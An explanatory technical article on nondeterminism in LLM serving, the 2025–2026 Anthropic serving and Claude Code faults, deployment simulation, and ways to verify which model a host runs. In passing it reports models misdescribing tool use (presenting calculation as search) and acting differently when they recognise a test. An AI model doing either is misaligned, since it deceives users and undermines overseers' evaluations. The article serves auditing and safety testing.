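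*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect of prefix caching on 80 tool-use tasks in llama.cpp and vLLM, with greedy decoding and one request at a time. With caching off, repeated runs matched in every token and every reported probability, in all ten combinations of model, weight format and serving program. Turning caching on changed what the agent did in 36% to 91% of the tasks.

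Quantization made caching change the output much more often. For Qwen2.5-7B in llama.cpp, caching changed the output on 37.4% of tasks at 16 bits and 82.5% at Q4_K_M, averaged over ten task orders. The rounded weights don't seem to be the main reason. Near ties between the top two tokens were only about 1.2 times as common in the quantized builds, but caching shifted the gap between those tokens almost five times as much at 3 bits as at 16. When the experimenters converted the 4-bit weights back to 16-bit numbers and ran them with 16-bit kernels, they could no longer distinguish the divergence from the 16-bit model's.

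Researchers often simulate quantization in tests by rounding the weights and running the model at 16 bits. Kaya's experiments suggest that this captures the average shift in compliance but would miss the extra instability that comes with real 4-bit kernels.

The order of the prompts can also affect the results. By default, llama.cpp has a second cache that stores whole conversations and picks the one most similar to a new request. Two runs of the same 80 tasks differed on 1 task with this cache off and on 31 with it on. Restoring the cache to the same state reproduced the outputs exactly, so the differences weren't random. On a set of maths problems, caching corrected some wrong answers and made some right ones wrong, with no detectable net change in accuracy. A refusal rate might be similarly stable even if individual replies change, but nobody measured that here.

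### Fixing the order of additions

The easiest way to get repeatable outputs in a small test is to send one request at a time to a single machine with prefix caching off. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, this was enough to make outputs repeat exactly, including with 3-bit and 4-bit builds. A busy service can't work this way because it has to process requests together to be affordable.

**Batch-invariant kernels** always divide a sum the same way, however many requests there are. For attention over 1,000 earlier tokens, an ordinary kernel might use four pieces of 250 to keep four cores busy, and a different number of pieces when traffic changes. A batch-invariant kernel might always use pieces of 256, which gives three full pieces and one of 232. Thinking Machines Lab's version took 42 seconds to generate 1,000 short replies with Qwen3-8B, compared with 26 seconds normally. LMSYS reduced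 the average slowdown to 34% in SGLang. When it was released in September 2025, the SGLang version didn't support mixture-of-experts models or tensor parallelism over more than two GPUs.

**A fixed tree of additions** extends this to different numbers of GPUs. Zhang and colleagues add terms in pairs, then add the pairs, and so on:

((a₁ + a₂) + (a₃ + a₄)) + ((a₅ + a₆) + (a₇ + a₈)).

One GPU can compute the whole expression, two can each compute half, and four can each compute one pair. The additions are the same in every case. The table shows the average number of different outputs per AIME'24 problem when the researchers varied the batch size and the number of GPUs. They used fixed random seeds, so any differences came from the arithmetic.

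| Model | Configurations | Ordinary kernels | Batch-invariant | Batch-invariant with fixed tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12 | 12.00 | 7.87 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 12 | 12.00 | 7.97 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 9.60 | 7.20 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 9.00 | 6.90 | 1 |

Batch-invariant kernels alone don't stop outputs from differing when a model runs on several GPUs. Combining them with a second method made Qwen3-8B 22% to 63% slower on four GPUs.

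**Checking tokens afterwards** avoids slowing down everyone's requests. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, found that if just one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a deterministic reply, SGLang had to use the slower kernels for all of them. Throughput fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second. LLM-42 instead generates tokens with the ordinary kernels and then checks them:

1. It runs a fixed number of the new tokens through the model again. Since the input always has the same shape, the kernels always add in the same order.
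2. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the one from the check, and discards the rest.
3. It overwrites the KV cache with the values from the check, so that earlier rounding differences can't affect later tokens.

When one request in 11 required deterministic output, this system generated 911 tokens per second. Even when every request did, it recomputed at most 11% of tokens. Gond and colleagues tested only one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and the method doesn't make different types of GPU produce the same output.

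**Higher precision** helps with that last problem. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast stores weights at 16 bits but converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than running the whole model at 32 bits, and under 3.4% of problems diverged. Cooper and colleagues' ReproFuse goes further by fixing the order of additions and replacing tensor cores with the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units, whose rounding follows a published standard. The outputs of its linear layers, which do most of a model's arithmetic, were bitwise identical on the A100, L40S and H100. One problem still diverged across 12 combinations of model and test, because ReproFuse doesn't control the attention kernels.

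ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, but neither uses the GPU's fastest hardware. In a separate test, ReproFuse's matrix kernels typically took 2.4 times as long as versions that use tensor cores when generating tokens, and 5.6 times as long when processing a prompt.

None of these four methods yet gives a 4-bit model identical outputs on different numbers and types of GPU. Zhang and colleagues leave quantized formats to later work, and ReproFuse runs on one GPU with 16-bit weights. Cooper and colleagues point out that existing 4-bit kernels work against reproducibility because they choose their settings separately on each device and use tensor cores for speed.

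### What determinism is worth for safety

Gond and colleagues list safety audits among the tasks that need exact repeatability. If a tester reports that a model gave instructions for a weapon, exact repeatability lets the developer reproduce the reply and look for its cause. It also ensures that when two builds answer the same prompts, none of the differences between their answers come from traffic or leftover cache entries.

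Exact repeatability also makes faults easier to see. An operator could send the same 100 prompts every night and compare the replies with stored copies. If the system is deterministic, one changed token means something in the configuration has changed, such as a kernel, a driver or the weights. On an ordinary system, a fault like the mixed-precision error at Anthropic in 2025 can be missed among the usual variations. Outsiders usually can't control the batch or the hardware, so they have to compare outputs statistically.

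A deterministic model can still give the same harmful reply every time. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that exact repeatability shouldn't be the default goal. A language model has many possible replies to a prompt, some more probable than others, and a test that looks at only one misses the rest. They report that rare harmful replies appear only when testers vary the prompts and collect many samples, so single deterministic runs underestimate the risk. They also warn that a jailbreak, once found, works reliably on a deterministic system.

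They prefer two weaker kinds of stability. Distributional reproducibility means that the frequencies of different replies stay the same across seeds, batches and hardware. Semantic stability means that the meaning stays the same even if the words differ, for example that the model still refuses. These are closer to what matters for safety, because a refusal that begins "I can't" is as safe as one that begins "I cannot".

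Testing a single reply to each request can miss harmful behaviour. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 98% of the time and complies the other 2%. Greedy decoding would produce a refusal on every run. But if 100 users sent the request to a service that samples its replies, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of them got a harmful reply.

Deterministic execution doesn't require greedy decoding, so it still allows varied replies. SGLang can calculate random noise from a seed, add it to the tokens' scores, and pick the token with the highest total. Changing the seed gives the usual variety, so a tester can collect 100 different replies to a prompt and later reproduce each one by reusing its seed.

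Rerunning a greedy test on different GPUs is also a poor substitute for sampling. If the first token determines whether the model gives the refusal (98% probability) or the harmful reply (2%), the gap between the two tokens' scores is about 3.9. That is roughly 60 times the median shift that Cooper and colleagues measured with 16-bit arithmetic, so rounding errors would almost never produce the harmful reply, while sampling would produce it about once in 50 tries.

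Numerical differences still affect sampled text slightly. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities on Nvidia and Huawei chips while varying the other prompts in the batch. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied most, and the variation was similar in all four models tested. But these changes seem to have little effect on average results. When Yuan and colleagues sampled answers to 500 maths problems using 16-bit arithmetic, average accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 0.6 points across batch sizes and GPU counts, some of it due to ordinary sampling noise.

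Deterministic execution with many seeds per prompt therefore makes sense for a safety test. The tester also needs a second set of replies from the service in its normal mode, under realistic traffic, because deterministic modes use different kernels from the ones that usually serve users. A fault in the usual kernels might never appear in the deterministic test.

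## Three serving faults at Anthropic in 2025

In August and September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models got worse replies because of faults in the systems that ran the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three separate faults that overlapped in time. The company's evaluations failed to catch the problems users were reporting.

Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and customers reach it through Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The company aims for the same quality everywhere, but each kind of chip needs its own optimised code. The same model therefore runs on several serving stacks, and one can develop a fault while the others keep working.

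| Fault | Began | What happened | Models | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Requests went to servers set up for very long contexts | Sonnet 4 | from 4 September |
| Token corruption | 25 August | Very unlikely tokens sometimes got high probabilities | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | by 2 September |
| Compiler | 25 or 26 August | The most likely token sometimes disappeared | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September (Haiku), 12 September (Opus) |

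A wrong setting on the TPU servers caused the token corruption, which put Thai or Chinese characters into some English replies and obvious syntax errors into code. Neither this fault nor the compiler fault affected Bedrock or Vertex AI, so testing Claude there would not have revealed them.

### Requests on the wrong servers

Anthropic was preparing servers that would let Sonnet 4 handle a million tokens of context. From 5 August, 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to these servers by mistake. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent more short requests to them. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were misrouted. On Bedrock, the share peaked at 0.18%. Anthropic doesn't explain why these servers gave worse replies.

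About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A fault can affect that many users even if it misroutes only a small share of requests. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, 30% of users would have been affected after about 45 requests each.

The requests weren't independent, because the routing was "sticky". Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-ups usually went there too, so some users got a long run of poor replies while others noticed nothing. Sticky routing can also mislead testers, because someone who sends 500 prompts in one session may be testing only one kind of server.

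### A workaround that hid a deeper fault

The compiler fault occurred in the step where Claude picks its next token. Before sampling, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and removes the rest. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.07, 0.025 and 0.005, a threshold of 0.99 keeps the first three. The software therefore has to sort the tokens by probability, and because Anthropic splits each model over tens of chips or more, the chips have to do this together.

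Claude computes the probabilities in BF16, a 16-bit format, but part of the TPU works natively in 32 bits. To save time, the compiler can run some operations in 32 bits and leave others at 16. In a simplified example, one operation might record the highest probability as 0.5013, while another rounds it to 0.5000. A step that selects tokens with a probability of at least 0.5013 would then select none. In Claude's case, operations at different precisions gave different results for which token was most likely, and the most likely token sometimes dropped out altogether.

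In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most likely token occasionally went missing at temperature 0, and added a workaround. In August 2025, engineers traced the missing token to the mismatched precisions and rewrote the sampling code. They believed they had fixed the root cause, so they removed the workaround.

The workaround had also been hiding a fault in another operation, approximate top-k, which quickly finds the most likely tokens. This operation should make mistakes only among the least likely tokens, where they hardly matter. But for certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token. Whether the fault appeared depended on which operations ran before or after approximate top-k and on whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on CPUs.

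Anthropic switched to an exact version of the operation and ran some additional steps in 32-bit precision, accepting a small loss of efficiency. Its engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but they undid the change there too.

### Whether refusals changed

Anthropic describes the effect on the quality of replies but doesn't say whether Claude's refusals changed. The compiler fault could have affected them, because whether a model refuses depends heavily on the first tokens of its reply. Suppose a model begins its reply to a harmful request with "Sorry" 90% of the time, "Unfortunately" 7% and "Sure" 3%. If the fault removes "Sorry", the other two share the whole probability, and the chance of "Sure" rises from 3% to 30%. But if all the likely alternatives also begin refusals, only the wording changes.

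Anthropic says it missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A model that writes one wrong token in a program may correct it a few lines later. Qi and colleagues' tests with forced harmful openings suggest that a model may recover less reliably when it should refuse. Normal benchmark scores during the incident would therefore be weak evidence that Claude still refused harmful requests reliably.

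### Why the average hides a local fault

Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases it to a small group first. The company admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to have no common cause. When complaints surged on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with a load-balancing change made that day.

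A simple calculation shows how hard it is to find such a fault from an overall failure rate. Suppose a model fails on 5% of test prompts on healthy servers and on 15% on faulty ones. These two rates are invented, since Anthropic hasn't published any. If 0.8% of prompts reach the faulty servers, the overall rate is

0.992 × 5% + 0.008 × 15% = 5.08%.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

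n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

prompts before the change and as many after it. The table applies this to the shares that Anthropic reported.

| Share of prompts reaching faulty servers | Overall failure rate | Prompts needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18% (Bedrock, at its peak) | 5.018% | 23 million |
| 0.8% (first weeks) | 5.08% | 1.2 million |
| 16% (worst hour) | 6.6% | 3,300 |
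| 100% (testing the faulty servers directly) | 15% | 140 |

If a refusal test sends a few hundred prompts through the same routing as other traffic, it will almost certainly miss a fault that affects 0.8% of that traffic.

If an operator doesn't know where the fault is, they have to test every group of servers separately. With 100 groups, a 5% significance level would produce about five false alarms per round. Dividing the level by 100 solves this but raises the requirement to about 330 prompts per group. The total of 33,000 prompts, plus a reference set from servers known to be healthy, is still far fewer than 1.2 million.

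The groups have to be based on whatever might cause a fault, such as chip type, the context length a server is set up for and software version. Load also matters, because the compiler fault appeared only at certain batch sizes. A test that sent one request at a time to an idle TPU could have missed it.

### Complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026

Users complained again in March and April 2026, this time about Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the systems that ran the models were working properly, and the cause was three changes to the product built around them:

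- **Less reasoning.** On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- **Lost reasoning.** From 26 March, Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it do so on every later turn, and Claude carried on with less and less memory of why it had chosen its approach. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
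- **Shorter replies.** On 16 April, a new line in the system prompt limited final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25. The company removed it four days later.

Only the last two faults went undetected in testing. Anthropic knew that medium effort made Claude slightly less capable, but misjudged how much users would mind. The deletion bug got through human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Weeks of testing showed no sign of harm from the length limit. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

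As in 2025, each change affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, which made the combined effect look random. A nightly test of the model through the API might have detected the 2025 faults, but it would not have detected these changes. The system prompt, the reasoning setting and the handling of old context are as much a part of the tested configuration as the kernels. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to have more of its staff use the public build.

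The company again doesn't report any effect on safety behaviour. There could plausibly be one, because an agent that loses its earlier reasoning may also lose its reasons for deciding against a risky step.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that users had also pointed out that Claude Code hands some tasks to the smaller Haiku model, which they can see only in detailed logs. A safety test of Opus wouldn't cover those tasks. InfoQ also describes an independent audit in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. Users can therefore detect a change in behaviour from their own logs, though Anthropic's records were needed to separate the three causes.

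### Replaying real conversations

After the 2025 incident, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Refusal tests could run the same way. To avoid the dilution problem, the operator would have to record which server answered each prompt and start a new session for each one, so that sticky routing doesn't keep sending the prompts to the same server.

OpenAI has developed a different kind of check, which uses past conversations in place of test prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduces the method, called Deployment Simulation. It has four steps:

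1. Take a random sample of recent conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have a judge model label the replies for each kind of misbehaviour, which gives a forecast of how often it will occur.
4. After release, apply the same judge to real traffic and compare.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

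*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, makes more cautious claims. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was more useful where rates changed a lot. In the 13 cases where the rate of some disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly in 12, while a set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7.

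In the paper's test most relevant to serving, GPT-5.4 replayed its own conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same as in production, any gap between the forecast and actual rates had to come from chance or from the environment, meaning the sampling software and the tools available to the model. The environment was the main source of the largest errors. For example, Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator, while presenting this as a search, in 1.7 out of 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. They suspect that most of the environment error arose because they generated the replies with different sampling software from that used in production, a problem they have since addressed. The browser may also have behaved differently in the simulation, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to serving. Still,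 the same model can misbehave at a very different rate when its environment changes.

An operator could use the same design to check a 4-bit build or a new kernel by replaying the same conversations in the old and new configurations. This would take many conversations, because misbehaviour is rare in ordinary traffic. If 10 in 100,000 replies are harmful, detecting a doubling would take about 235,000 replies per configuration, by the formula above. OpenAI says its own experiments are limited to behaviours that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages. Checking refusals therefore takes fewer replies with a fixed set of harmful requests, but replays can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for.

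Agents are harder to replay because their tools can change files or send messages. For coding agents, OpenAI had a second model imitate the tools' responses. When this model had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only connections, a judge could barely tell the simulated sessions from real ones.

### When tests and production differ for other reasons

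A model may also behave differently in a test because it can tell it's being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or evaluations. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, along with 5.1% of replayed conversations and at least 98.9% of every group of traditional tests.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in production. All six models behaved worse in the tests than in production. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the objective of the evaluation did, and the right and wrong objectives shifted the results in opposite directions. The gap was largest in the models that most often guessed the objective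 wrongly.

So an agent can score 80% in a safety test and 90% in production even if the serving stack is working correctly. A tester can check for serving faults by sending identical prompts to the live service and to a reference copy with the same weights, system prompt and settings. The model has the same chance to recognise the test in both, so a consistent difference points to the serving stack.

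## Checking from outside which model a host is running

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company can host the model and sell access to it. Customers see only the replies. They can't see whether the host used the wrong chat template, or saved money by rounding the weights or compressing the KV cache.

### Moonshot's tests for hosts

Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models. After it released Kimi K2 in 2025, users complained about unreliable tool calls, the structured commands an agent uses to start a search or run a program. The company's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the results with those from Moonshot AI's own API.

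The test has two measures. Trigger similarity is an F1 score for how well the host and Moonshot agree on when to call a tool. It combines the share of the host's calls that Moonshot's API also made with the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made. Schema accuracy is the share of tool calls in a valid format. The table gives some November 2025 results for the K2-0905 version.

| Host | Tool calls | Trigger similarity | Schema accuracy |
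|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | – | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | at least 80% | 100% |
| Together | 1,266 | at least 80% | 72.0% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 644 | 50.6% | 84.5% |

Moonshot's API scored only about 84% when the company compared it with itself, because the API samples its replies. Moonshot therefore accepts any score above 80%. A perfect schema score is weak evidence about the weights, because hosts can get one by blocking any token that would break the format, as Moonshot recommends.

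A host can also score low without having changed the weights. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes running the published K2-0905 weights in vLLM and getting 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's API. vLLM had left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the user's text instead of replying. It also turned empty messages into a list that the chat template pasted into the prompt, and it rejected calls whose ID had an unexpected format. Fixing the prompt raised valid calls to about 1,000. Much of the remaining gap came from calls to tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's API blocks these with a component that isn't part of the published weights.

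In April 2026, Moonshot released a broader suite with its K2.6 model. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many odd benchmark scores had come from wrong sampling settings, but that large differences between hosts remained after the company enforced the right settings on its own API. The suite has six checks:

- **Pre-verification** tests whether the host enforces the required settings, such as temperature. A host has to pass this before the others.
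- **OCRBench** is a five-minute test of reading text in images.
- **MMMU Pro** tests whether the host prepares images correctly.
- **AIME2025** uses maths problems with very long answers to expose KV cache faults and damage from quantization.
- **K2VV ToolCall** is the tool-call test.
- **SWE-Bench** tests the model as a coding agent. Moonshot hasn't published this part because it needs a special test environment.

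The full suite took about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia H20 GPUs each, or up to 240 GPU-hours. Moonshot later released K3 in July and the 3-trillion-weight K3.1 Pro in October, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

None of the six checks measures safety behaviour. A host could match Moonshot's scores on all of them and still refuse fewer harmful requests, as did builds in Kadadekar's audit that kept their quality scores. A refusal test with 500 harmful and 250 harmless requests would add little computation, because each request needs only one fairly short reply. By comparison, the AIME check collects 32 answers to each problem and allows up to 98,304 tokens per answer.

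### Replaying a reply with the same random seed

Benchmarks can show that a host gives worse answers, but a small change to the model may not affect the scores. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more sensitive check, Token-DiFR, which compares the host's individual tokens with those a trusted copy of the model would have chosen.

Most serving programs, including SGLang, sample by multiplying seeded random numbers by the temperature and adding them to the tokens' scores. If the host and the verifier use the same seed, they should therefore nearly always pick the same token.

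The verifier runs the prompt and the host's finished reply through its own copy of the model in a single pass, which gives the scores at every position. At each one, it works out which token it would have picked after the host's text so far. A single different token therefore doesn't throw off the rest of the comparison, as it would if the verifier wrote its own reply. The score for one position is

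δ = (ℓ_v + T·g_v) − (ℓ_h + T·g_h),

where v is the verifier's preferred token, h is the host's token, ℓ is a token's score in the verifier's copy, g is its random number and T is the temperature. If both picked the same token, δ is 0.

Suppose the text so far is "The sky is" and the temperature is 1.

| Next token | Verifier's score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
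| clear | 4.6 | 0.8 | 5.4 |
| green | 2.0 | 1.1 | 3.1 |

The verifier would pick "clear". If a rounding error on the host's GPU lowered the score for "clear" by 0.15, the host would pick "blue", and δ would be 5.4 − 5.3 = 0.1. A host running a different model might return "green", which would give a δ of 2.3. The verifier caps very large values, averages δ over many tokens, and raises an alarm if the average is higher than honest hosts produce.

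Replaying a reply takes less compute than generating it because the GPU can process all the tokens at once. Karvonen and colleagues put the usual gain in throughput at three to five times. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) claim in *VeriLLM* that such a check takes only about 1% as much compute as generating the reply. But their formula divides the prompt's length by the combined length of prompt and reply, which leaves out the work of replaying the reply. Checking only a small sample of replies saves more compute, and is enough when a fault affects all of them.

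### What the replay detects

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,000 ordinary chat prompts. With an honest host, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a batch of tokens from a changed model scores higher than a batch from an honest host. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect detection.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three, 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC of 0.9993. The table gives a stricter version of the AUC, which counts only thresholds that wrongly flag less than 1% of honest batches.

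| Change by the host | 100 tokens | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.792 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| FP8 KV cache | 0.537 | 0.587 | 0.718 | 0.930 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

An auditor who must avoid false alarms therefore needs closer to 1,000 tokens than 300 to detect 4-bit weights, which is still only a few replies.

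The shared seed also makes cheating harder. A simpler check measures how probable the host's tokens are under the verifier's copy of the model. A 4-bit model's tokens are less probable on average, but the host can hide this by lowering the temperature. When the temperature was lowered from 1.0 to 0.89, the simpler check did little better than chance at detecting the 4-bit model, while Token-DiFR still worked.

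Rare faults need a different way of combining the scores. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that picked randomly between the two most likely tokens at 1% of positions. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average δ didn't reliably reveal the bug, but counting only the very largest values did, with an AUC of 1.0 at 10,000 tokens. A similar check would probably have detected Anthropic's missing-token fault of 2025, provided the verifier's own copy didn't have the same fault.

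Token-DiFR needs a host that lets customers set the seed and reveals its sampling code. Greedy decoding uses no randomness, however, so anyone with the weights can already check a host that way. Karvonen and colleagues did this for five hosts of Llama-3.1-8B in November 2025, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's replies were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. A high score indicates a difference from the reference, but not its cause.

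A good result for one model is also weak evidence about a host's other models. Groq was the closest to the reference here, but it had one of the two lowest trigger similarities for Kimi K2-0905. A dishonest host could also run the right model only for greedy requests, which few ordinary users send.

### The cost of accepting several kinds of hardware

An honest host may use different GPUs from the verifier, or split the model over more of them, so its scores will differ slightly. To accept all honest hosts, the verifier has to tolerate the largest of these differences. The table gives the value of δ that only 1% of tokens exceeded when the verifier used one H200 GPU.

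| Host's configuration | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the verifier | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Four H200 GPUs, tensor parallelism | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One A100 GPU | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One H200 GPU, Hugging Face software | 2.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FP8 KV cache | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 4-bit weights | 1.35 | 1.36 | 1.04 |

Hardware made almost no difference for the two smaller models. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, by this measure, an honest host using an A100 looked slightly worse than one that had compressed its KV cache, and an honest host using Hugging Face's software looked worse than one using 4-bit weights. The likely reason is the model's mixture-of-experts routing, which can magnify tiny errors.

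Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of the honest group because they considered the difference too large to treat as noise. Even so, the remaining mix of GPUs made the change in temperature undetectable. When the host and verifier used the same GPU type, software and split, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

They also suggest a simpler way to set the tolerance. The verifier makes a small deliberate change to its own copy, such as using an FP8 KV cache, and accepts any difference no larger than the one this change causes. This is convenient but risky, since Xu and colleagues found that an FP8 cache made Qwen-2.5-7B refuse fewer harmful requests. A verifier should accept a change as noise only if a refusal test has shown that it is harmless for that model.

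### Fingerprints of the activations

The tokens in a reply are weak evidence of which model produced them, because a changed model usually picks the same token as the original. Its activations, however, differ slightly from the original's at every token. The host can therefore send a short fingerprint of the activations with its reply. The verifier then replays the reply through the original model and compares the resulting fingerprint with the host's.

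TOPLOC, an earlier method, uses 258 bytes to record the 128 largest activations of the last layer for every 32 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues' Activation-DiFR reduces thousands of activations to a few numbers by multiplying the list of activations a by a random matrix P, which the host and verifier both generate from a shared seed. The score is the distance ‖Pa − Pâ‖, where â is the verifier's own list. Random projections like this roughly preserve distances, so a large difference in the activations still produces a large score.

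The fingerprinting method Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC of 0.9997 from two tokens, and an FP8 cache from about 16 tokens. It needed 0.31 bytes per token to detect an FP8 cache in Llama-3.1-8B with an AUC of 0.999, while TOPLOC needed 0.63. These requirements rose to 7.25 and 32 bytes per token when the host ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on an A100 and the verifier used an H200, so mixed hardware is a problem for fingerprints too.

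Sources disagree about whether TOPLOC detects quantization. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, lists changes in precision among those TOPLOC can detect. Karvonen and colleagues say that its standard threshold, which is the same for every model, misses these changes. In their tests, the data TOPLOC collects were good enough to detect 4-bit weights well once they set a threshold for each model.

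Fingerprints don't need a shared sampling seed, but for the same reason they can't show how the host chose its tokens. A host could write any text, such as a harmful answer in place of a refusal, run the correct model over it, and send valid fingerprints. An auditor who cares about refusals therefore has to check the tokens as well.

### Tests that need only the replies

Customers can also test a host without its help. In model equality testing, by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, the customer collects several replies to each prompt from the host and from a trusted reference, then asks whether both sets could come from the same distribution. The test computes

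MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2·E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are replies from the reference, y and y′ are replies from the host, and k measures how similar two texts are, for example by the share of positions with the same character. If replies match each other at 60% of positions within each set and also between the sets, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 0. If they match at only 50% between the sets, it is 0.2. With an average of ten replies per prompt, *From Models to Services* reports, the test detected a range of changes with a median power of 77.4%, so it still missed a typical change almost a quarter of the time.

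Such tests are weakest at detecting small changes. Karvonen and colleagues cite a related test that compares one reply from the host with 100 from the reference and can't reliably tell 8-bit models from unquantized ones. Results also vary by model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested a simple text classifier on replies collected by Gao, Liang and Guestrin. The classifier separated 4-bit and 8-bit versions of a 70B Llama model from the 16-bit one almost perfectly, with AUCs of 1.00 and 0.99. The AUCs for an 8B Llama model were 0.53 and 0.45, no better than guessing.

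A host may also recognise the test. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from the distribution of their one-token answers, using at most a few hundred output tokens per audit. It warns that a host can spot published test prompts and send them to the genuine model. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) also takes into account hosts that change the model only some of the time or adapt their routing. Fresh prompts that look like ordinary traffic reduce this risk. Wang and colleagues designed a network that goes further by sending its GPU operators replays and real requests in the same format, so that the operators can't tell them apart.

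*Token Arena* (2026) compares hosts with the developer's own API on 1,024 prompts, gives each a fidelity score out of 100, and labels those below 95 "quantized or modified". But a host can differ considerably for other reasons, such as the older chat templates at Cerebras and DeepInfra, so a low score alone doesn't prove that the model itself was changed.

An outsider usually has no reference copy of a model whose weights are secret. A customer can compare today's replies with last month's and notice a change, but can't show that either set came from the model the developer tested.

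### Proofs that a model produced a reply

A cryptographic proof lets anyone check a host's computation without having the weights. The host first publishes a commitment, a short value that, like a file's hash, ties it to one exact set of weights. With each reply, the host then sends a proof that the committed weights produced that reply.

This can work because checking a calculation often takes much less computation than doing it. Suppose a host claims that multiplying two matrices A and B, each 1,000 by 1,000, gives C. Repeating the calculation takes a billion multiplications of individual numbers. A verifier can instead pick a list r of random numbers and check that A(Br) = Cr, which takes about three million. A wrong C would almost certainly fail this check. Proof systems use related methods to check a whole model, and commitments let the verifier do this without having A and B.

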